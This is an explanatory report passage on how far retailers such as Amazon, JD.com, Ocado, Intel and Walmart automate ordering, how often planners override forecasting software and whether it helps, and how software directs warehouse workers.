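In 2025, Amazon announced another model, which adds information such as weather patterns and holiday schedules to sales history. It was already in use in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil. Amazon says the model contributed to a 10% improvement in long-term national forecasts for sales events and a 20% improvement in regional forecasts for millions of popular items. These figures also come from the company itself, but they are much more plausible than a 15-fold gain.

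The model can still lack information that many people have. Abhishek Gupta, a SCOT director, told Inside Retail in October 2025 that forecast errors for clear backpacks kept appearing around the United States. Taylor Swift was on tour, and fans were buying bags that stadiums would let in. A vendor manager might have anticipated that demand, just as one might have known about an advertising campaign.

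### How the decisions feed one another

For kettles that Amazon resells, separate programs forecast demand, buy the stock, assign it to warehouses and, once a customer orders, choose which warehouse ships the kettle. Some large warehouses supply smaller ones nearer to customers, so a kettle may move twice before anyone buys it.

The final choice of warehouse affects the earlier steps. If the nearest warehouse has no kettles, the program may ship one from farther away, so demand at each warehouse depends partly on what the others have in stock. The customer may also see a late delivery date and buy a different kettle. Jeffrey Maurer, a SCOT vice president, acknowledged that most of the group's systems had assumed that demand for each product was independent of demand for the others, even though the staff knew it was not.

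When Amazon promised two-day delivery and could ship from almost any warehouse, it only needed to coordinate buying and placement loosely. Same-day delivery made the location of each item much more important. In 2016, SCOT began designing a "multi-echelon" system, which plans purchases and locations together across all layers of warehouses.

Planning is hard because products compete for warehouse space. Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon's inventory planning system* describes handling this with a mathematical technique called Lagrangian decomposition, which in effect charges products rent. Suppose a warehouse has room for 1,000 more items, but the best plan if space were free would be to send 500 kettles and 700 toasters. The software adds a charge for each item stored and recalculates. At, say, 10 cents a week, the best quantities fall to 400 kettles and 600 toasters, which fit. Once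 the charge is right, the software can plan each product separately and still stay within the limit, instead of solving one enormous problem for the whole catalog. SCOT calculated such charges for storage and for the flow of goods at every warehouse.

Yan Xia, a SCOT scientist, won over his colleagues with a simulation that predicted a steep fall in shipping costs. The team then ran three experiments in the live business between 2018 and 2020. The first, which joined parts of the new system to the old platform, cut costs. In the second, Xia recalls, "Most things didn't work as expected." The team fixed the bugs, added features such as order cut-off times in a third experiment, and put the system into full use in 2020. Amazon says the system had a large and statistically significant effect on how close products are to customers, but gives no number. The failed second experiment is a reason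 to be careful with results that come only from simulations.

### How much money is involved

In autumn 2022, Salal Humair, another SCOT vice president, said the group was directing "hundreds of billions of dollars of product flows". This is the largest figure Amazon has given, and it is often unclear what such figures include. According to an Amazon job advertisement online in May 2026, the forecasting team's models influence hundreds of millions of dollars in automated inventory decisions every week. That is between $5 billion and $52 billion a year, far less than Humair's figure.

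The two numbers don't necessarily conflict. Product flows may include independent sellers' goods, or count an item each time it moves, and the advertisement may cover only some of the purchases. Neither number measures how much money software commits without a person's approval.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, says that SCOT's distribution of products among warehouses saves hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is at most about 1% of the flows that Humair described.

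### What people still decide

Independent sellers still choose how much stock to send to Amazon, though Amazon can limit the amount, as it did when warehouse space ran short during the pandemic.

Software may soon make more of these decisions. In September, Westmoreland (2026) announced in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* that sellers could let Amazon's assistant restock products and adjust prices within limits they set, even while they were logged out. She wrote that sellers accepted the assistant's recommendations more than 90% of the time, but it also gives advice on advertising and product pages, so the rate for restocking alone could be quite different. If many sellers turn the feature on, Amazon's software will help decide both what the company buys and what its sellers send in.

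The pandemic also showed how much work people had to do to keep the automation running. SCOT had a tool for matching incoming stock to warehouse space, which it used mainly before Black Friday. In AWS's *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic*, Xia says the tool went from being used in perhaps two countries for eight weeks a year to about a dozen countries all year. To cope, his team ran simulations on samples of less than 5% of the stock. SCOT also changed its software to favor goods that customers needed quickly, such as baby food, over things like camera lenses.

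Explaining the software's decisions also takes many people. Humair said in 2022 that hundreds of employees answered questions from sellers and others about why they had more stock than before, or why their products were in stock less often. A single question could take hundreds of hours of work. These investigations still seem to take SCOT a lot of work, since in July 2026 Amazon was advertising for an engineer to join a new team that would automate them with AI agents.

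Amazon's buyers now spend more of their time on the information that goes into the software. Herbrich once found that the forecasting system had no predictions for some basic clothes, including white socks. Misspellings and odd names had produced 58,000 color categories, and the forecasts returned to normal after staff standardized them. Another Amazon advertisement from July 2026 is for an "Instock Specialist", whose duties include adjusting the inputs for automated ordering. The specialist also manages purchase orders to prevent stockouts, so at least some orders still get human attention.

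These input changes make the usual measures of delegation less informative. Suppose a specialist learns of a promotion and raises a kettle's sales forecast from 900 to 1,400. The software then orders 500 more, and nobody edits the order. The order counts toward the touchless share and not the override rate, although a person effectively chose the quantity. Amazon could report a touchless share close to 100% while its staff still influenced many of its purchases.

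They can't influence most of them individually, though. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles 10,000 to 100,000. An Amazon spokesperson said Herbrich meant the numbers only as an example. Even with 10,000 products, a 40-hour week would leave about 14 seconds for each.

### What Amazon has not disclosed

Amazon has not published its current override rate for purchase orders, or the order size, if any, that requires a person's approval. It has said that staff overrode a small percentage of decisions in trials more than a decade ago, but gave no exact figure. It is also unclear how much of its buying now uses learned policies like the one Madeka and colleagues tested. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three more live tests at an unnamed "large e-retailer", but they covered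 only thousands of products.

According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers ignored many recommendations from software that suggests where warehouse workers should go, and asked their superiors to turn off its staffing controls. This is the closest thing to a disclosure about overrides in 2026, but it is weak evidence of how often buyers resist software's decisions. Warehouse managers can see when an area is short of workers, while a buyer may not find out for weeks that an order was wrong.

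Amazon has not published the order value above which a person must approve a purchase, and this threshold is especially important for judging how much it has delegated to software. Everything Amazon has published is consistent with a threshold of $10,000, which would leave human buyers with a large role, or one of $10 million, which would leave them with almost none.

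## How far have other retailers and manufacturers automated ordering?

Several other companies have disclosed more than Amazon about how much of their ordering is automatic, and some report figures above 95%. Yet in a January 2026 survey, only 10% of supply-chain leaders said they would trust AI to decide independently. Part of the gap comes from what the figures count, as following a single order shows.

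### From stock record to supplier

Suppose a retailer's ordering program runs every evening. For one kettle model, the stock record shows 150 in the warehouse and 200 on the way. The program forecasts sales of 600 before a later order could arrive, and the retailer wants 100 in reserve, so the target is 700 and the shortfall is 350. The supplier ships kettles in cartons of 12, so the program rounds up to 30 cartons, or 360 kettles, which cost $7,200 at $20 each.

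The proposed order then has to pass three checks. The price must match the contract, the quantity must be within 50% of the usual order of 300, and the total must be below a spending limit of $10,000. This order passes, so the program writes the purchase order and sends it to the supplier electronically. If it had failed any check, it would have gone into a queue of exceptions for a buyer to approve, change or cancel.

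None of these checks involves counting the stock in the warehouse. If 50 of the 150 kettles are missing, the program orders about 50 too few, and the order still passes. Planning software can also have the wrong settings. *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a report from the consulting firm BCG (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), describes a medical technology company whose planning software had unrealistic lead times and capacity limits and an incomplete view of its stock. The software overstated how much the company needed to make even when the demand figures were accurate, and planners had to correct it by hand. Fixing the settings, the forecasts and the planning process removed about $100 million of demand that did not exist.

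### The spending limit sets the touchless share

Suppose the retailer sends 1,000 orders a week, worth $6 million in total, and a few large orders account for much of the money.

| Order value | Orders per week | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 600 | $0.3 million |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 300 | $1.2 million |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 90 | $2.7 million |
| Over $100,000 | 10 | $1.8 million |

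If the spending limit is the only check that stops an order, the same software with the same forecasts has a touchless share of 60% by number of orders but only 5% by value when the limit is $1,000. Raising the limit to $10,000 increases these shares to 90% and 25%, and raising it to $100,000 increases them to 99% and 70%.

The quantity check also affects the touchless share. With the $10,000 limit, the share drops from 90% to 81% if one in ten of the 900 smaller orders is too far from the usual quantity. If the retailer widens the tolerance until only one in fifty fails, the share rises to 88%. A manager can therefore meet an automation target by loosening the checks, without improving the software.

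Companies can also agree on tolerances with each other. KPMG's *The new supply chain mandate* (2026) recommends a digital "handshake" that automatically updates a supplier's production plan when a customer's forecast changes by less than an agreed amount. If software agents also handled the exceptions, as the consulting firm suggests, many might never reach a person.

### Companies that publish a figure

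From May to August 2020, JD.com, one of China's largest retailers, tested a neural network that recommends order quantities directly, without a separate optimization step. The trial covered tea utensils and condiments, and sales managers could accept, edit or ignore each recommendation. *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the "auto-replenishment rate", the percentage of order value that came from the network and that managers accepted without changes, rose from 14% to about 71% in two months.

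Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at JD.com, take the increase as a sign that the managers were convinced. They may be right, since the products in the pilot also turned over faster than similar products that people ordered manually. But the algorithm team stayed in close contact with the managers and watched the rate in real time, which may have encouraged the managers to accept more.

A manager still accepted each JD.com order, so the company's rate is also not a touchless share. Retailer A in the earlier example, whose planner approved most orders unread, would score about 98% on this measure if its orders were of similar value. BestHub's *How JD Retail's AI Innovations Are Transforming Supply Chains, Advertising, and E‑Commerce* reproduces a later post from JD.com's retail technology team, which puts replenishment at "over 85% automation" but does not define "automation".

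Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells its technology to other supermarkets, comes closest to publishing the share of ordering done without human involvement. Straub, chief data officer of its technology arm, writes in *Why Online Grocery Needs Advanced Technology* that the system orders over 95% of stock "without the need for any manual intervention" for retailers that use its supply-chain AI. Ocado's *Forecasting the future* (2025) gives a higher figure of "up to 98%" of stock, but with "minimal" intervention rather than none. Because "up to 98%" could describe one especially automated customer, it does not show that the typical share rose.

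Both numbers come from a company that is selling the system, and neither comes with a count of exceptions. Ocado also lets planners override the forecasts, so they can change orders indirectly, as at Amazon. Still, groceries are a demanding test because overbuying quickly leads to waste. Straub reports that only about 0.7% of the stock Ocado orders in Britain goes unsold, compared with an industry average of 2% to 3%.

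Automatic buying on this scale dates back to at least 2017, when BusinessMirror reported that the German retailer Otto let a system buy around 200,000 items a month from other brands with no human intervention. The system used about 3 billion past transactions and 200 variables, including the weather, to predict what customers would order. Without Otto's total purchases, we can't tell what share of its buying was automatic. Alibaba's touchless share on Tmall is also unknown.

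The highest figure comes from the chipmaker Intel. Its planners automatically accepted over 99.5% of the inventory targets that its software calculated each week, according to *Analytics Makes Inventory Planning a Lights-Out Activity at Intel Corporation*. In 2018, the process covered about 85% of Intel's finished-goods inventory. However, these targets set how much stock to hold at each location and, unlike purchase orders, don't commit money to a supplier.

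Intel took more than a decade to move to automated ordering. When its pilot began in 2005, planners overrode the software about half the time, according to Supply Chain Dive. The project team recorded their reasons and adjusted the algorithm, and planners overrode it less often as it improved. The pilot covered only some of the processors that Intel sold in retail boxes, so the rest served as a comparison group. Intel met demand on time more often for the products in the pilot, with less stock. Planners now concentrate on difficult cases, such as products in short supply and new products in uncertain markets.

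### Fresh food

Fresh food is harder to order automatically than durable goods because an oversized order may spoil within days, but supermarkets are trying. Headlines in Chain Store Age report that the American chain Albertsons has put AI-based replenishment into all its fresh departments, and that Stater Bros., in Southern California, is replacing manual store ordering. Wakefern, a cooperative of retailers, is more cautious and uses AI agents to assist its fresh-food buyers. The headlines don't show how often staff follow the systems' recommendations.

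The available figures on automated ordering come from vendors. SymphonyAI's *Replenishment & Allocation* says that an unnamed European grocery group used to pass 20% to 40% of its distribution-center orders automatically and now passes more than 70%. For another European grocer, the company claims 20% fewer shortages, 10% less waste and a 15% cut in the effort spent reviewing orders, which would still leave staff with most of that work.

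### Walmart moves stock between stores

Retailers can also automate decisions about stock they already own. In Mexico, Walmart uses a system called Self-Healing Inventory, which detects when a store has too much of a product and automatically reroutes supply to the stores that need it most. Walmart (2025) said in July that the system had saved more than $55 million, but did not give the period or explain what it compared the costs with.

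Walmart's description doesn't mention a person approving transfers. The system may decide on its own, but a corporate article could easily leave out an approval step. The company's other statements don't make this clear. In December, Walmart (2025) wrote that agents "continuously make micro-decisions" about delivery routes and driver assignments, and also that it was "keeping people in the loop", but it did not say what those people approve.

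Unusual events seem to get more human attention. Indira Uppuluri, who runs Walmart's supply-chain technology, told CIO Dive (2026) that in an emergency such as a fire, the systems propose actions and employees carry them out. It would make sense for Walmart to leave ordinary transfers to software and disruptions to people. A mistaken transfer between stores wastes a truck trip and perhaps loses some sales, while a mistaken purchase can leave the company with goods it can't sell.

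### A chatbot negotiates with suppliers

Walmart has also automated some of its contract negotiations. It has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because paying buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it gained. Walmart licensed a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with these smaller suppliers.

Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes the three-month pilot, which began in Canada in January 2021. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, had revived the project at Walmart. The five buyers who took part chose suppliers of goods and services that Walmart uses rather than sells, such as carts and fleet services. Of around 100 suppliers invited, 89 agreed to participate.

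The chatbot followed structured scripts. It asked for a discount in return for early payment, or for more time to pay. In exchange, it could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract that it could otherwise end immediately. It also offered some suppliers the chance to sell more. Suppliers answered at their own pace and could make counteroffers.

The chatbot reached agreements with 64% of the 89 suppliers. Walmart had needed only 20% for the pilot to pay for itself. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart improved the scripts and added the United States, Chile and South Africa, the agreement rate rose to 68% and the average saving to 3%.

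The pilot had no comparison group, and Walmart chose suppliers from whom it clearly stood to get better terms, so the results may not apply to tougher negotiations. Walmart interviewed only suppliers that had reached an agreement. Of those, 83% called the system easy to use, though some would still have preferred to talk to a person.

People decided in advance what the chatbot could concede. Buyers helped write the scenarios, and lawyers checked that the script and the resulting contract met company standards. Pactum's *Capture savings* describes the same arrangement for its customers in general. They set rules and thresholds before launch, and anything outside them goes to the customer's staff. These limits work much like the spending limit on a purchase order, but they apply to contract terms that the software agrees to.

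Other firms leave the final decision to a person. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. The paper, by Revilla and Saenz, classifies Walmart's negotiations over replenishment terms for low-margin, frequently bought products as fully autonomous. This goes further than automating negotiations for carts and fleet services, because replenishment terms affect what reaches the shelves.

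### What the surveys asked

The 10% figure comes from a survey that the research firm Researchscape ran for RELEX, which sells planning software. The 514 respondents were leaders in retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chains, and the results give more weight to countries with larger economies. RELEX (2026) reports that 54% preferred AI to make recommendations and people to make the final decisions. In Britain, Germany and France, 15% were willing to trust fully independent AI decisions (Briggs, 2026).

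RELEX does not describe the 10% consistently. Its March release says these leaders would trust AI to make "fully independent" decisions. RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026), published in June, first says that they trust it with critical decisions without human review, and later that they are comfortable letting it make "some decisions solo". A manager could agree with the last statement and reject the first two. All three concern trust or comfort, so they don't measure how many orders go out unreviewed. For example, someone who wants people to finalize decisions may work for a company whose replenishment program sends thousands of unreviewed orders every night.

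Gartner's *Preparing Supply Chain Planners for the AI-Enabled Future* (2026) reports that 84% of chief supply chain officers expect the decisions of autonomous agents to affect less than 10% of the cost of goods sold. It does not give the number of people surveyed, the wording of the question or the date by which they expected this. Gartner concludes that most planning decisions will still involve planners, but the share of cost affected is a poor measure of the number of decisions. In the example above, the $1,000 limit let software send 60% of the orders, which accounted for 5% of the spending. The question was also about agents, which might not include conventional ordering programs.

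KPMG's survey sounds much more optimistic. Among 462 senior leaders at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 78% expected their operations to reach a "moderate-to-high level of autonomy" by 2027. KPMG doesn't define that level, so an executive could give this answer and also agree with Gartner's 84%.

Respondents may not count long-standing replenishment software as AI, and none of these surveys reports a direct question about this. RELEX suggests that some of the 15% of respondents with no plans to adopt AI may already be using it without realizing, and says its own software has contained a specialized form of AI for 20 years. It offers no data for the first claim, and because it sells such software, it benefits from a broad definition of AI.

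BCG's survey is better evidence. In late 2025, the firm asked more than 180 planning leaders which uses of technology had delivered the most value, allowing several answers. Inventory optimization was chosen by 52%, AI by about 20%, and agents and generative AI by 7%. At least 30% must therefore have chosen inventory optimization but not AI. Yet Garro and colleagues' own definition of AI in planning includes traditional optimization. Many leaders who value software that manages their stock evidently don't call it AI, although listing the two separately in the questionnaire encouraged that distinction.

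Different labels probably don't explain the whole gap. Companies with high automation rates have more reason to publish them, so JD.com, Ocado and Intel are unlikely to be typical. More than 70% of the companies in BCG's survey had invested in advanced planning systems, but Garro and colleagues report that many planners at companies with such systems go back to spreadsheets or older tools.

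## How often do planners override the software, and does it help?

Planners who keep using the software still change its forecasts, from about 5% of them at one company to more than 90% at another. On average, the changes improve accuracy a little or not at all. Downward changes mostly help, but upward ones often make the forecast worse.

### Scoring one adjustment

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 kettles, a planner raises the forecast to 108, and customers buy 112. The software's forecast was off by 12 and the planner's by 4. Forecast value added is the software's error minus the planner's, or 12 − 4 = 8. A positive number means the planner's change helped. If customers buy only 96, the errors are 4 and 12, and the value added is −8.

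A planner can also adjust a forecast in the right direction but by too much. If the software forecasts 100 and sales are 112, any final forecast between 100 and 124 is more accurate than the software's. A final forecast of 130 misses by 18 instead of 12, for a value added of −6.

The score also depends on how good the software's forecast was, since a poor one is easy to beat. It therefore helps to compare both the planner's and the software's forecasts with a naive forecast, which assumes that next month's sales will equal this month's. If the planner beats the software but not the naive forecast, the company might do better to replace the software.

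### How often planners change forecasts

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a 2006 working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, reports that staff at four British-based companies adjusted only 19% of 66,068 forecasts. Most of those forecasts came from the one retailer. At the three manufacturers, staff adjusted between 61% and 92%. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers the same companies and reports that staff adjusted 75% of forecasts on average, including 91% at the food manufacturer and about 8% at the retailer. That average is much closer to the manufacturers' rates than to the share of all forecasts adjusted.

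The retailer's low override rate probably has more to do with limited time than with trust in the software. Its four forecasters had to make over 26,000 forecasts a week, which left about 22 seconds for each in a 40-hour week.

The manufacturers' staff had more time, but they spent some of it on changes too small to matter. Fildes and Goodwin suspected that staff made these changes to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early, then tire and approve the later ones with little scrutiny. The pharmaceutical company held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. People also readily find explanations for random swings in a sales graph, then adjust the next forecast to match.

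Planners may override newer software less often. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analyzed 30 million AI-generated forecasts from 2019 for a large European grocery retailer, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners changed about 5% of them, or 1.5 million. Only half of the changes improved the forecast, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from KLU, the German university where two of the researchers work.

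### Which changes help

The broadest evidence comes from *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. That share ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across datasets, according to *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024), so a company can't assume its planners are close to the average.

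The direction of the change matters a great deal. The 2006 working paper gives these average errors, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that staff changed:

| | Direction of change | Software's forecast | After the change | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers | Down | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer | Up | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
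| Retailer | Down | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the result was on average about as inaccurate as a naive forecast, which assumes that sales will stay the same. But the median error for these forecasts fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, which suggests that a minority of wildly optimistic changes caused most of the loss in accuracy. The retailer's downward changes made its forecasts more accurate, but the naive forecast was still better.

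Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A forecast can be 300% too high but never more than 100% too low, so excessive increases can produce larger percentage errors than excessive cuts. But increases were also more often in the wrong direction, regardless of how the size of the error is measured. At the manufacturers, sales came in below the software's original forecast after 34% of increases, and above it after 28% of cuts.

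Large changes tend to be better than small ones. The manufacturers' staff got the direction right 55% of the time for the smaller half of their increases and 74% of the time for the larger half. For cuts, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin explain that people make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Optimism may explain why staff got the direction right less often for increases than for cuts, especially when colleagues in sales and marketing were enthusiastic about a promotion.

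Overall, the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes. Judging by the working paper's figures, however, this is an average over the downward changes alone. Across all adjusted forecasts, the improvement would have been about 9 points, still more than double what the companies achieved. But a ban would also have blocked useful increases, such as those for a promotion the software had no data on.

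### When a forecast is really a stock target

When the retailer's forecasters raised a forecast, they were often estimating a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out, rather than the most likely sales. Their upward changes therefore look very inaccurate when judged as forecasts. Similarly, in the newsvendor example, the right order was 113 although expected demand was 100, so 113 would be too high as a forecast.

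The retailer's practice still had problems. Staff called the adjusted numbers "forecasts", so other managers could easily have taken them for expected sales. Nobody had worked out what risk of a stockout was worth accepting. The same allowance can also be counted twice. If a planner raises the newsvendor's forecast from 100 to 113 to be safe, and the ordering program then adds its usual 13, the order becomes 126.

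Telling people to predict only the most likely demand may not solve this. Fahimnia and colleagues describe earlier laboratory experiments in which forecasters raised their forecasts to meet availability targets, even though they were told not to and were rewarded for accuracy. In their own experiment, with 313 mostly experienced participants, high targets led to more overforecasting during sales promotions.

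### What planners know that the software doesn't

The best argument for letting people change forecasts is that they have information the software can't get. KLU reports that in certain cases, when planners at the grocery retailer knew about something like a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that a change would help rose to more than 70%. But planners also adjusted for weather and discounts that the AI system had already accounted for. In the pooled data, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that forecasters effectively used information the software lacked. A statistical correction for the planners' bias, applied after their changes, improved the forecasts.

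The KLU researchers recommend helping planners understand how the system makes its forecasts, so that they know when to step in. This is sensible but might backfire. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues tested an interpretable and an uninterpretable model that advised staff at a fashion company on product quantities. They warn that the interpretable kind can lead to worse decisions (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*).

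Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared different amounts of human involvement in forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold to a large Chinese online retailer. Human input helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low. It was least likely to help with short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high, which may be when planners feel the strongest urge to intervene. The researchers statistically matched similar products rather than assigning them at random, which makes the evidence weaker.

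### Store managers change the timing of orders

An override can look like a mistake because the software's objective is incomplete. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar et al., 2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations at five supermarkets in one chain. The managers consistently ordered earlier than the software advised, moving orders from peak days to quieter ones.

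The software did not account for the work of unpacking deliveries and shelving goods, or for the extra sales that fuller shelves might bring. Store managers considered both when they changed its advice, and their changes depended on factors such as the number of units in a case and the product's shelf space. Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a rule that learned from these changes and adjusted the software's advice automatically. The rule spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same average stock. The overrides were therefore useful partly as data, which a company would have lost by banning them.

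### Two experiments with opposite results

Retailers care about accurate forecasts mainly because accuracy affects profit. Two large field experiments at spare-parts retailers measured profit directly.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a tool that flagged slow-selling car parts for removal from particular stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations and kept the parts on the shelf. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and the tool's recommendations in a random selection of others, a design described in George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

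For new parts, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The tool had little sales history for these parts because dealers, not independent retailers, handle most repairs while a car is under warranty. Merchants could ask the manufacturers that supply the dealers which parts were selling. The average effect across all parts was negative because most parts were older. The gain on new parts held up in every statistical check, but the overall loss was only marginally significant in several.

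The second experiment let people step in earlier. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to make the inventory decision. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. The paper's web appendix covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and shows that the products in the two groups had similar margins, stock levels and supplier sizes.

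Product age explains only part of the difference between the two results. New products again gained the most, but they made up 3% of the products in the second experiment. Merchants also increased profit on the more profitable half of established products, whereas their overrides on established products lost money in the first experiment.

A plausible explanation is the stage at which people step in. A merchant who refuses to remove a part replaces the tool's decision completely. When a merchant raises a forecast from 10 to 11.5, however, the algorithm still determines whether the increase justifies more stock, so a mistaken change may have little effect. Most of the changes in the second experiment were moderate, averaging 13% to 17% for established products.

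But the direction of the overrides differed too. In the first experiment, merchants overruled advice to remove parts, so every override kept more stock. Optimism pushes people in the same direction, and the forecasting studies found that upward changes were the unreliable ones. In the second experiment, the merchants' changes varied widely but averaged close to zero. The first experiment also covered only parts that the tool had judged to be poor sellers. To separate these explanations, a retailer could randomly divide its products into three groups and let merchants change the forecast in one, the final decision in another, and nothing in the third.

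The merchants in the second experiment intervened far more often than was useful. The most profitable fifth of products accounted for about 97% of the estimated gain, and the changes reduced profit on some of the less profitable products. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of low-margin established products, compared with 82% of high-margin ones.

Forecast value added would also have understated the benefit. The merchants' changes did not significantly improve accuracy for large suppliers' products, but they added more profit there than for small suppliers' products. Errors on a profitable part cost more than errors on a cheap one, but an average error weights them equally.

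### What an override rate can show

Both experiments had high override rates, but the overrides lowered profit in one and raised it in the other. Low rates are just as hard to interpret. They may mean that the software is good, that planners trust it without checking, that they have no time to check, or that they have learned not to interfere, as at Amazon, where managers had to defend each change.

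People may even override software most when its advice is best. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the abstract of a talk about a field experiment with store managers, reports that managers departed furthest from the software's advice when it was most precise. They were more likely to comply when demand was erratic and the software did worst. The researchers call this a "compliance trap". If the pattern is common, a falling override rate could mean that the software is getting worse. But the pattern isn't universal. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites research in which analysts were more likely to override an AI system when it had made a mistake.

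An overall override rate can also hide the effect of outside pressure on planners. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of one product category at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode 48% of recommendations about which stores should stock which parts. Roughly four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. Managers were no more likely to override recommendations for independently owned stores than for the company's own, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores were downward, compared with 7% for company stores. Managers reported that the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a sales ploy, and the managers tended to go along with the owners' preferences.

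Better records could distinguish between these causes.

| Possible cause | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| Good software | Small errors in the outputs that nobody changed, and overrides of most of the large errors |
| Unquestioning trust | Planners open and read the outputs, but change no more of them when the errors grow |
| Pressure not to interfere | Planners start changes and abandon them, or the rate drops when a new approval rule begins |
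| Inattention | Approvals a few seconds apart, and deliberately planted errors that get through |
| Habit | Many small changes with no new information behind them, and value added close to zero |

At a minimum, the company has to keep the software's original number after someone changes it, and record who made the change, when, and why. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on the same survey, recommends making managers justify changes in writing and then checking the results. The check is essential because people can find explanations even for random swings in a graph, so a written reason doesn't show that a change was sound.

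Orders are harder to check than forecasts. Once it has the sales figures, a company can compare them with both the software's forecast and the planner's. But if a planner cuts an order from 400 kettles to 300 and all 300 sell, the company can't see directly how many of the other 100 would have sold. It can find out whether such cuts help on average by ignoring a small random share of overrides, as the car-parts retailer did, and comparing profits when overrides are ignored with profits when they are followed. It would have to exempt changes that prevent an obvious disaster, so the comparison would miss some of the most valuable overrides.

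All of these studies concern how much to order or whether a store should stock a part. None tested whether planners notice a wrong destination. A planner who reliably spots an inflated forecast might still approve sending 400 kettles to Leeds instead of Bristol, so the planted errors would need to include some wrong warehouse codes.

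## How far does software direct warehouse and delivery workers?

The people who pick, pack and deliver goods get the software's output as instructions, often one item at a time, and have far less room to change it than planners, who can usually edit what it proposes. Researchers call the use of software to assign, pace, monitor or discipline work "algorithmic management". In large warehouses, many of the software's small decisions during a shift take effect without anyone's approval. Warnings and dismissals more often involve a supervisor, though sometimes the supervisor's only involvement is the power to cancel them.

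### A picker's shift

Suppose a picker logs in to her handheld scanner. The warehouse management system has already grouped 20 customer orders whose items are stored near one another, so that she can collect them on one cart. It has also planned her route between the shelves, which is a small version of the routing problem for delivery vans. The screen shows one task at a time, with the shelf, item and quantity. She scans the shelf and then the item, and if both codes match the task, the next one appears.

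Each scan by a warehouse picker records the time. A picker who collects 120 items in an hour averages 30 seconds per item. An eight-minute gap between scans counts as idle time whether she was chatting, helping a colleague or looking for a kettle that wasn't on its shelf, because the record doesn't include the reason for the gap.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, documented the thresholds used to monitor workers in Amazon's French warehouses. One indicator flagged scanners inactive for ten minutes or more, and another flagged pauses in scanning of between one and ten minutes. A third flagged workers who shelved an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because people working that fast were thought likely to make mistakes.

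Software can also suggest where people should work. Amazon is testing a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Internal documents include projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Amazon calls these numbers inaccurate and says they come from hypothetical models.

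### A driver's round

A delivery driver starts with a list of stops in a planned order, which some carriers let drivers change. At Amazon, software also directs drivers after they arrive at a stop. Amazon says its Wellspring system identifies convenient parking spots, building entrances and shared mailrooms, partly from photos earlier drivers took to prove delivery.

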